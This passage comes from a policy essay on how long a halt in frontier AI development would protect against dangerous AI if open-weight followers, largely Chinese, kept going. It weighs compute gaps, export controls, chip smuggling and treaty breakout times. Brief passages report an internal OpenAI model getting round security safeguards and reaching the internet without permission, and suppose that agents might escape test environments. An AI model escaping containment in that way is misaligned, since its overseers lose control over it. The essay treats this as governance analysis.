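A stricter halt could restrict research as well as training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI or could endanger the treaty's verification methods. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This should be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) classes researchers as high-risk if their permitted work resembles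 forbidden research or if they have the relevant expertise, which would include almost everyone a halt had left idle. Such rules could stop the small-scale research and the departures of researchers, but only in countries that enforced them.

### Followers' own ideas

Followers also make their own discoveries. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that grades several attempts at the same problem against one another. A shortage of chips can even encourage this, because companies tend to be more willing to try an untested method on a small training run than on a very expensive one.

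The followers' spending also suggests that they don't get most of their ideas for free. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could get the leaders' methods without experimenting. Epoch AI cites an estimate from other industries that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. Spillovers of that size are valuable, but a company could survive without them.

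Ideas also reach the frontier companies, which read academic papers and can study any open-weight model in detail. Followers can study each other's models in the same way, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba would still be learning from one another after a halt in America had stopped frontier development at OpenAI and Anthropic.

On the other hand, the largest advances have come from companies with the most compute. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, reasoning models and the scaling laws that predict how a model improves with size. Epoch AI therefore doubts that companies with little compute will out-invent those with a lot. But the leaders made those advances while they were free to use their chips for ever larger models. In a long halt, followers would carry out the largest new training runs, so they would probably be the first to confirm ideas whose benefits show only at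 scale. If they published the results, the halted companies could use them as a proof of concept when they restarted.

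## Whether followers have the compute to catch up and go further

Frontier companies have far more of the chips needed for large training runs than the companies that publish weights, but the best open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier. Whether they could pass it once the leaders stopped depends on which parts of their work are short of chips, because it is much easier to use fewer chips for some parts than for others.

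### What the chips are for

AI companies use compute to run experiments that test which designs, data and training methods work, to train the models they will release, and to serve those models to users. Experiments take up most of the compute, according to Epoch AI.

A follower can use less compute for all of these. It can skip experiments whose results a leader's product has revealed, and distillation reduces the compute it needs for training. Publishing the weights also moves some of the serving onto other people's machines. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips in data centres around the world already run Chinese models for customers. The developer earns less when others serve its model, but it can keep more of its own chips for research.

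Chinese developers also design their models to need less computing. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan describes models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek has also reduced the computing needed for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. The computing needed for attention rises steeply as a text gets longer, and DeepSeek's version limits this by relating each word to only a selection of the earlier words. Moonshot has a different method, which can handle texts of up to a million tokens.

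These designs narrow the gap only if the leaders don't use them too. If a design halves the compute everyone needs, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten reported no strong evidence that DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 used compute more efficiently than American models.

### How large the gap is

Followers are usually described as ten times poorer because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. OpenAI outspent them by even more. Comparisons between whole countries give somewhat smaller ratios. In October 2026, Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, put the American advantage over China at nine to one. Two weeks later, Dan Wang put it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

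Parrack's compute ratio between single companies is much smaller, at about 3.5 to one for a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart, which is probably a giant such as Alibaba or ByteDance. But small companies like Moonshot and Z.ai make most of the strongest open-weight models, and a tenfold gap is the better estimate for them.

For final training runs alone, Epoch AI has estimates for individual models. The table sets them beside the models' scores on its capabilities index.

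| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the compute. The later of DeepSeek's two models scores four points higher than the earlier one, with no increase in compute. That is a rate of about eight points a year, while the closed frontier was gaining 14. With better methods and data alone, DeepSeek therefore improved at roughly 60% of the frontier's pace. This is only one company over six months, and the uncertainty in each score is as large as the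 gain. DeepSeek could also learn from American models throughout, so its pace without them might have been slower.

Jared Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which means each used less than 17 times the compute used for Kimi K2.5. The real gap is probably smaller, since Moonshot's later Kimi K3 is a much larger model and, according to Kaplan, public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

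A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40% of their rated speed. That is a large number of chips for Moonshot, but not for China as a whole.

So final training runs do not look like the followers' main problem. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if it is used mainly to find better methods. In May, Anthropic's policy staff argued in *2028* (2026) that better algorithms cannot replace compute, because finding them takes a great many experiments. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and competes with the companies those controls would hurt, but its argument matches how AI companies spend their compute.

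### From more chips to faster research

A company with ten times as many chips cannot do research ten times as fast. It can run ten times as many experiments at once, but many experiments depend on the result of an earlier one, and some of the extra ones will test worse ideas. Parrack allows for this by estimating that about 3.5 times the compute makes research roughly 1.9 times as fast when both companies have equally capable models.

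The figure of 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5. Under a square-root rule, four times the compute doubles the speed of research, and ten times the compute roughly triples it. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI research, so the rule is only a reasonable guess.

Parrack uses the calculation to argue that the US has room to slow down, because its companies could match Chinese research with a fraction of their compute. The calculation can also help estimate *s*₂, the followers' speed factor in the lead phase. Followers now advance about as fast as the frontier with fewer chips. Suppose that what they learn from the leaders fully makes up for their smaller compute, and that this help ends when they reach the frozen level. A follower with 1/3.5 of a leader's compute would then advance at 1/1.9, or 0.53, of its old speed. In the running example, with a lag of four months and six months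 to the danger level, the halt would protect for a little over nine months. For a follower with a tenth of the compute, the speed factor would be 0.32 and the protection would last about 17 months.

This is a second way to estimate the slowdown from losing distillation and the leaders' ideas, so it should not be added to the earlier estimates. Its weakness is that the number of chips a follower controls could change. If a developer with a quarter of China's AI chips gained access to all of them, its compute would quadruple, which would more than close a 3.5-fold gap. Parrack considers whether China could pool its compute when the US could not. Pooling would take a political decision and some time, but a long halt would provide the time and might give China a reason to do it.

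### How long better methods would take to close a tenfold gap

A follower might know the leaders' methods but have a tenth of their training compute and get no new chips. It could then reach the level at which the leaders halted only by using its compute ten times more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) estimates that algorithmic efficiency at the frontier improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes log 10 ÷ log 6, or 1.29 years, a little over 15 months.

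If progress in methods were half as fast on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would rise about 2.4-fold a year (the square root of six), and the follower would need 31 months to close the gap. If efficiency instead rose sixfold a year and new chips doubled the follower's compute every year, it would need 11 months.

All these times are longer than the six or seven months that open-weight models have typically taken to beat a frontier record, mainly because they are based on the frontier's rate of sixfold a year. At the faster catch-up rates, a tenfold gap would close in ten months (at 16-fold a year) or in under seven (at 60-fold). The 15 and 31 months therefore apply to followers who have stopped learning from the frontier companies' models and products, and an ordinary halt would not stop that learning.

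Beyond the frozen level, the sixfold rate applies, and the follower is also handicapped because the frontier companies would have enlarged their training runs while improving their methods. If their training compute had tripled each year alongside a sixfold gain in efficiency, they would have made 18-fold progress a year. A follower with no new chips would have only the sixfold gain, so its speed on a logarithmic scale would be log 6 ÷ log 18, or 0.62 of the frontier's. The halt in the running example would protect for nearly eight months, or about 17 months if methods improved half as fast.

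The slower rate deserves to be taken seriously because *Ho and colleagues'* figure describes an industry whose stock of chips was growing quickly, and some of the progress in methods came from that growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which forecasts how the length of task that AI can complete would grow if compute grew more slowly, explicitly assumes that compute, not researchers, is the bottleneck in finding better algorithms. On that assumption, if a follower's supply of chips stopped growing, its training runs would stay the same size and its methods would improve more slowly.

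According to the paper, this assumption fails if AI systems become good enough researchers to improve AI without more chips, which it calls a "software-only singularity". Slower growth in compute would then no longer hold back progress in the same way. If a halt froze the frontier just short of that point, followers might need little extra hardware to take the last step.

### Where the halted companies' chips would go

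A company that stopped training stronger models would still have its data centres, which it had used mostly for research. Leaving the chips idle would be the safest option for everyone else, but it would also be the company's most expensive one, because chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear. A company would probably do this only under an agreement that capped compute.

The company would more likely use the freed compute to serve more users. Parrack's case for slowing down rests largely on this use. If China put half of its compute into research and the US, with nine units of compute to China's one, matched that amount, the US would have 8.5 units left for other work and China would have 0.5. The American advantage in running AI would rise from 9:1 to 17:1. Parrack also wants some of the freed compute to go to safety and security. Better security would protect the frozen models from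 theft.

Safety research could use a lot of compute. Testing a model's behaviour over long tasks means running it many times, and many alignment methods require training copies of an existing model. But some of this work resembles ordinary capabilities research, so a company with a large surplus of chips would have ample opportunity to do capabilities research under the name of safety.

Of the possible uses for the freed compute, only renting it to followers could undo the halt. American law now restricts renting large clusters to Chinese companies, but it does not stop anyone from renting them to American or European developers of open-weight models. Some of these developers would hardly need to rent. Amazon produces its own AI chips, partly to meet demand from the frontier companies, and it also makes Ergo, which was the best American open-weight model in early December. If its largest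 customers halted and gave up capacity, Amazon could give that capacity to its own researchers. Nvidia, which sells most of the industry's chips and also publishes model weights, would be in a similar position.

The effect could be large. If an American follower six months behind doubled its compute and otherwise carried on as before, by the square-root rule it would go 1.4 times as fast. It would reach the frozen level after a little over four months and the danger level in month 8.5 of the example. A Chinese follower only four months behind, going at its old speed, would reach the danger level in month 10. The halt would therefore protect for two and a half months, and the first dangerous open-weight model would be American. Whether this can happen depends on which companies the halt binds.

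Even if no halted company rented its chips to a follower, spare capacity would lower the price of computing everywhere. Frontier companies might also cancel orders for new chips, and chipmakers would then look for other buyers. Both effects would help every follower that can buy legally.

### How Chinese developers get their chips

Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese developers have got around the restrictions by smuggling in chips and renting others abroad.

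*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If each chip accounts for one and a half to two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts is 750,000 to a million chips. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. A mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them first, so a server sent through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. Some of those servers contain no AI chips, and China may import them freely. But the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost around $400,000 on average, a price only AI servers reach.

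SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the estimate, sells the detailed data behind it, and outsiders cannot check all of it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws, according to the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). His statement is compatible with the estimate, because Nvidia's customers could have diverted the chips. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

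If the estimate is even roughly right, about a tenth of the smuggled chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations within a month or so. But one developer would have to acquire those chips and connect them in one place, and the smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many owners and in use for other work. Smuggling therefore makes a single large run possible, but it doesn't give any one follower a lot of compute for experiments.

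Chinese companies could legally rent American chips until November 2026, because American law covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. According to press reports cited by Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres on chips they could not have imported. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculated in May that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%. The release of Kimi K3 drew the US government's attention to the practice, and by August a US agency was mapping who rented what (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

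The result was a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on shipping chips. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of compute. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or stop. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also extends licensing to chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

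The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in US export rules, or about 760 H100s. A rented cluster just below it would take more than seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5, which is too slow for a competitive final run, but it could still run many experiments. The rule counts data centres that work as one system together, but a follower could still rent from several unconnected ones. The rule may therefore restrict large training runs more than the research that precedes them.

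The rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused loans for such projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the firm's count of $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business and its expectation that Chinese developers may train at home and serve users from abroad. Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from China, which Nanos and colleagues identify as a gap in the rule.

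If King's 60% is right and the rule removed all rented compute, Chinese developers would lose three eighths of their total, and by the square-root rule their research would slow by about a fifth. A halt that began after such a cut, with nothing else changed, would protect for about six and a half months in the running example instead of four. This gain is useful but depends on enforcement. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes Washington's choice as one between robust enforcement and trading the controls away in negotiations with Beijing, and expects something in between.

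### What China can make itself

China has ample electricity but too few good chips. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the US added, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and China cannot legally buy them. China also struggles to mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips.

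Estimates of the shortage differ widely, even from a single company. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told the Senate in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that their makers produced perhaps a hundred times as many. Multiplying those figures implies a gap of several hundred to one. In May 2026, Anthropic cited an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, a gap of 25 to one and then 50 to one. That analysis covers one company on each side and relies on their announced plans, so it is easier to interpret than the testimony.

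Huawei's share can fall without Huawei making fewer chips. If Nvidia's output doubled between the two years, Huawei's would stay the same. During a halt, Huawei's total output matters more than its ratio to Nvidia's, because every chip Huawei makes adds to the compute followers can use, however many chips Nvidia sells to companies that have stopped training.

Chinese-made chips would arrive too late to affect the catch-up phase, but they could matter in a lead phase of several years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the US keeps enforcing its export controls as poorly as it has so far, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to key equipment and components.

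### Whether compute matters more after the followers catch up

Epoch AI concluded in April that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the difference and compete at the frontier. Copying mainly helps them catch up, and Epoch AI doubts that their own discoveries would close the rest of the gap. This is the strongest reason to expect a chip shortage to hurt followers most in the lead phase, when they have to run experiments to find what they used to copy, and experiments are what they most lack the compute for.

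AI's growing role in research could also slow followers relative to the leaders. At the frozen level, a follower would have models about as good as the leaders had when they stopped, and could set them to work on the next generation. But running thousands of AI researchers and the experiments they propose takes chips, and the leaders would have been able to run many more AI researchers. The last stretch before the danger level, which would have taken the leaders six months, could therefore take a follower much longer.

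However, Epoch AI's verdict applies when the leaders are still advancing. A follower then needs nearly as much compute as they have to overtake them, but during a halt it needs only enough to go one step beyond where they stopped. Many of the strongest models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and China already has enough chips for runs of that size. Followers would also keep adding chips during the halt, unless controls were tight enough to stop them, so they would enter the lead phase better equipped than they are now.

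I find the case for a tighter limit in the lead phase more convincing, but I think the limit would slow followers rather than stop them. By the calculations here, they would move at between about a third and two thirds of their earlier speed in that phase, so the halt in the running example would protect for roughly seven to 17 months. Export controls could push their speed down towards a third, and spare American chips could push it above two thirds if an open-weight developer had them.

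An algorithmic breakthrough could make the estimate wrong, because a large enough saving in compute would compensate for a shortage of chips. Reasoning models are the only recent breakthrough that Epoch AI thinks might have been large enough.

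## How the protection depends on who is halted

A halt binds only the companies that accept it or that a government can compel. If it binds Anthropic and OpenAI but not Amazon, chips freed by the halt could speed up an American open-weight developer. If it binds every American company, the first dangerous system would probably come from China. The simple argument assumes that Chinese followers would carry on and publish what they build. Chinese officials and researchers have said plainly that they would carry on, but there is much less reason to think they would keep publishing.

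### Whether followers would carry on

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay on slowing down. Two days later, senior Chinese advisers rejected the idea at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays their remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, rather than a handful of company chiefs.

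Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, had given a similar answer in September. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports his view that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the risks American ones describe and should build faster. Huawei makes the chips those developers would buy, so Xu has a commercial reason to say so. But if he is right about why Chinese developers are unworried, they may become more worried as they catch up. Their own agents might start breaking out of test environments at about the time they reached the frozen level. The premise that followers carry on is therefore more likely to hold in the catch-up phase than in the lead phase.

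The advisers in Hong Kong did not reject every limit. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which is close to what worries Amodei. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, pointed out that a company may not know in advance when its model will exceed the limits it has set.

China's strategy may also make pushing past the frozen level less attractive. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, and that they accept models a year or two behind America's and hope to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. A government with those priorities might not pay for the experiments that the lead phase needs, though it could change its mind once taking the lead became less expensive.

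Nobody has yet offered China a halt that would bind it and America equally. The Chinese speakers were rejecting a pace proposed by American companies, one of which also wants to keep advanced chips from China. Their answer is good evidence of what China would do if America stopped alone, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a treaty.

### American opposition and Amodei's November plan

President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal because a slowdown would let China catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump told reporters, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. At the end of that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but not for a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and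 *police yourselves*". Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start".

Some critics also think a slowdown would end America's influence over open-weight models. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the model on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Leavy notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. But downloads measure popularity, and small models that run on cheap hardware can be very popular without being near the frontier.

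Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Under the speed limit, a company that developed a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. That power would be enough to impose a halt, although Amodei opposes one.

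*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60-to-90-day version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

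Amodei can propose this without waiting for China because the delays are shorter than the lead Amodei thinks America has. The essay says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A five-month delay would fit within a lead of that length, but would use up all of a four-month lead. Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills on chips that the essay supports, and summarises its answer to the worry about China as being that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

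Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any lead America has, and so would require a deal with China. Lifland would have America stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Irving argues similarly for one company stopping alone. In both cases the halt is meant to change what the others do, so the lag limits only how long the first party can wait for them to respond.

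### Whether a follower would publish a leading model

The benefits of publishing weights matter less to a company once it takes the lead. Publishing helps a follower attract customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers, and it frees some of the follower's own chips. A company with the best model could sell access to it, because customers would have no better alternative. If it published the weights, every competitor could immediately start from the same point.

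Past releases fit this account fairly well. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to that much more capable model instead. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and said the model rivalled the best American ones, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

Meta's position on open weights has shifted. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, and the company released Llama 3.1, which briefly matched the best closed models. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In July 2026 Meta signed the industry letter in defence of open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google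 and OpenAI also signed, after first abstaining. Both keep their strongest models closed, so signing the letter does not commit a company to publishing its models.

Moonshot is the best counterexample. It published its strongest models, Kimi K3 and then Kimi K3.1 Pro, when each was among the best in the world. But both were behind the American frontier, so Moonshot has not yet had to choose between publishing and keeping a lead.

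A follower can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering the data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because whoever downloads the model has to teach it the missing material. But the filter lowered the score by only about a tenth, perhaps because finding flaws in software depends so much on general programming skill. Without the filter, the model's gain over its predecessor, which scored 33%, was several times larger than that drop.

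The Chinese government could also forbid developers to publish model weights. In September its Foreign Ministry promised to continue "open" AI development, which suits a country whose models are spreading abroad. The government would have reason to reconsider if a Chinese model could attack Chinese banks and power stations as easily as American ones.

A follower would probably keep publishing its weights for most of the catch-up phase and become much more reluctant once it led. Developers behind it might still publish theirs. At the start of December, Amazon's Ergo was nearly three months behind K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers closed their models, Amazon did not, and both kept their old pace, the first dangerous open-weight model would arrive nearly three months after the first dangerous closed one.

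### A closed Chinese leader or an open-weight one

If a halt let China overtake America, the danger would therefore depend on whether the Chinese developer published its model. A closed model would give the developer, and probably the Chinese government, abilities that nobody else had. A published one would give those abilities to everybody, including criminals, but it would also end much of China's advantage, since American companies and agencies could download it too.

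An open leading Chinese model should therefore worry people less if they mainly fear Chinese power, and more if they mainly fear misuse. Developers could lose control of either an open or a closed model, but the developer of a closed one could at least try to switch it off, and the US government would know whom to contact. The US and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

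The harm from a Chinese lead is also disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover and how long it would last. It is also unclear why a better model should outweigh factories, energy, alliances and logistics. These are fair objections to treating any Chinese lead as a disaster, but they are weaker if the lead includes AI that can build its own successors, because a short lead could then grow quickly.

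### What different halts would gain

The formula from the start of the argument, *L*/*s*₁ + *m*(1/*s*₂ − 1), can be used to compare halts that bind different companies. The table again assumes that the frontier stops six months short of the danger level, and all its values are illustrative. The last column replaces the usual four-month lag with 6.7 months, the average time that open-weight models have taken to beat a frontier record.

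| Who stops, and what else happens | *L* | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Protection | With *L* = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company; its closest closed rival carries on | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 months | 2 months (rival's lag unchanged) |
| All American developers; followers abroad are unaffected | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 months | 6.7 months |
| The same, with the top models withdrawn | 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 11.7 months | 15.6 months |
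| Frontier companies; their researchers and chips pass to followers | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Everyone, including followers | – | – | – | As long as the agreement holds | As long as the agreement holds |

When one company stops alone, open-weight models hardly matter, because a closed rival will reach the danger level first. The estimate of two months' protection comes from Claude Mythos, which Anthropic's staff were using about two months before OpenAI released a model at the same estimated level. OpenAI presumably had that model for some time before releasing it, so two months is probably too high. If the company that stops is not in the lead, its halt gives no protection.

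Customers and staff might also move to the rival. If that made the rival 20% faster throughout, the protection would fall from two months to about three weeks. A company that stops alone can gain much more protection only if others follow its example.

The autumn's delays are weak evidence that they would. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic's delay followed in November. Anthropic says it acted to improve security and alignment, without an incident of its own. Neither company made its delay conditional on the other's.

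Neither delay amounted to a halt. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week wait will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a large training run and would have spent the following weeks on post-training anyway. A company that stopped only its largest runs would gain much less than the table shows.

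**All American developers.** The four months of protection in the table depend on a halt that covers American open-weight developers as well as the frontier companies. A voluntary agreement might easily miss some of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, but Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, is not on Basu's list of signatories. A law that limited the capability of models would cover Amazon without naming it.

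Four months is probably too low for a halt of this kind, because followers abroad would probably slow down in the lead phase. The earlier estimates put their speed in that phase at between a third and two thirds of their present speed, which gives seven to 16 months of protection. tilmanr and Schaeffer favour pacing among American companies even if no deal with China is possible, and the case for that is stronger if China would slow down too.

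The speed factor of 0.7 for the catch-up phase assumes that the best models are withdrawn as well, so followers get no new answers from them but keep the answers they have stored and the open models they can download. Ahmed reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which allows a rough check. If their lag grew from four months to nine over a year, they would make seven months of progress in twelve, a speed factor of 0.58. If it grew from six months to nine, the factor would be 0.75. Tighter chip controls would account for part of that slowdown, so 0.7 may overstate the effect of withdrawal alone.

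Withdrawing the models accounts for less than half of the gain in this row. If followers move at half speed in the lead phase anyway, the halt protects for ten months with the models still on sale. Taking them off the market adds less than two months and costs the companies all the revenue from them.

Restricting sales would be cheaper, but so far it has not kept out Chinese developers who distill frontier models, even though Anthropic's ban has covered majority-Chinese-owned companies worldwide since September 2025, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate.

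**Researchers and chips passing to followers.** A follower that doubled its compute would work 1.4 times as fast under the square-root rule, and a few experienced recruits could plausibly raise that to 1.5. In the lead phase, losing the leaders' ideas would otherwise slow the follower to two thirds of its old speed. The 1.5-fold gain would bring it back to its old speed, so *s*₂ is 1.

Without the extra chips and staff for that follower, the halt would have protected for seven months, so the transfer shortens the protection by more than four months. If the follower would otherwise have slowed to half speed, the transfer would raise it only to three-quarters speed, and the halt would still protect for nearly five months.

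Export rules make such a transfer to China difficult, but they do not stop an American company from using American chips. This row is therefore most realistic for a halt that binds only the frontier companies. A government could prevent much of the transfer by applying the same limit to every developer and to anyone who rents out chips.

### An agreement that binds followers

If followers stop too, the lag no longer determines when the halt ends. Suppose an agreement stops everyone for two years, and then all sides restart together. The frontier companies still need six months to reach the danger level, just as they would have without the agreement, so the agreement delays the danger by 24 months.

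The lag matters again if a developer cheats. Suppose a Chinese follower secretly resumes training in month 24, starting four months behind the frozen level. At its old speed, it would reach the danger level ten months later. The halted companies would need only six months, so they could still reach it first if inspectors discovered the breach within four months and the companies resumed training immediately. A government that wanted to stop anyone from reaching the danger level would have ten months to find the project and shut it down.

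The AI Futures Project published the best-known plan for such an agreement in July 2026, in a scenario called *AI 2040*. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the scenario's "Plan A" as an arms control deal in which America and China regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread development over perhaps a decade, with companies in several countries advancing slowly under supervision.

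*ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that Plan A would let other countries and companies catch up to near the frontier. This makes the deal easier for China to accept, since it would not have to agree to stay second. It also makes cheating quicker, because a follower already at the frozen level would need six months to reach the danger level instead of ten. The halted companies could then reach that level first only by noticing the breach at once or by working faster.

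### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that the country would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, a period negotiators call the breakout time. A September 2026 proposal would apply the same idea to AI by capping capability at a level from which a skilled, well-equipped team would need two to three years to build a dangerous system. The proposal counts a system as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

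Two or three years may be needed even if a breach could come to light in months, because nobody can forecast AI progress well and an estimated three years might turn out to be one. Governments could easily need that year to agree on what had happened and what to do. Progress also tends to speed up near the danger level, because a cheater can use the permitted models to do the research, and better models help more.

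A halt at today's frontier would fall far short of this if the danger level were six months away. Deleting the strongest closed models could force a cheater to start from further back, but nobody can delete an open-weight model. In the example, deletion would move the starting point back by at most four months, to the best open-weight model, and raise the breakout time from six months to ten. Even ten months is optimistic, because the researchers who built the deleted models would remember how to build them.

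The rest would have to come from limiting chips. To stretch ten months to 24, an agreement would have to slow a cheater to about 40% of normal speed. Under the square-root rule, a secret project could then have no more than about a sixth of the compute that a developer now uses. If no models were deleted, the limit would be a sixteenth. The square-root rule isn't exact, so these figures are rough, but they show how much harder the inspectors' job gets with each month of published progress.

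### What enforcement would need

Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to track because the most advanced ones all depend on ASML's machines, and ASML makes only about 60 of those a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Amodei supports, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location.

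Chips already in use are a harder problem. About 10,000 H100s could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in under three weeks, or complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly ten months. Those 10,000 chips are little more than 1% of the restricted chips that smugglers may already have brought into China. An agreement would therefore need a count of existing chips, checked by inspections, before it could rely on controlling new production.

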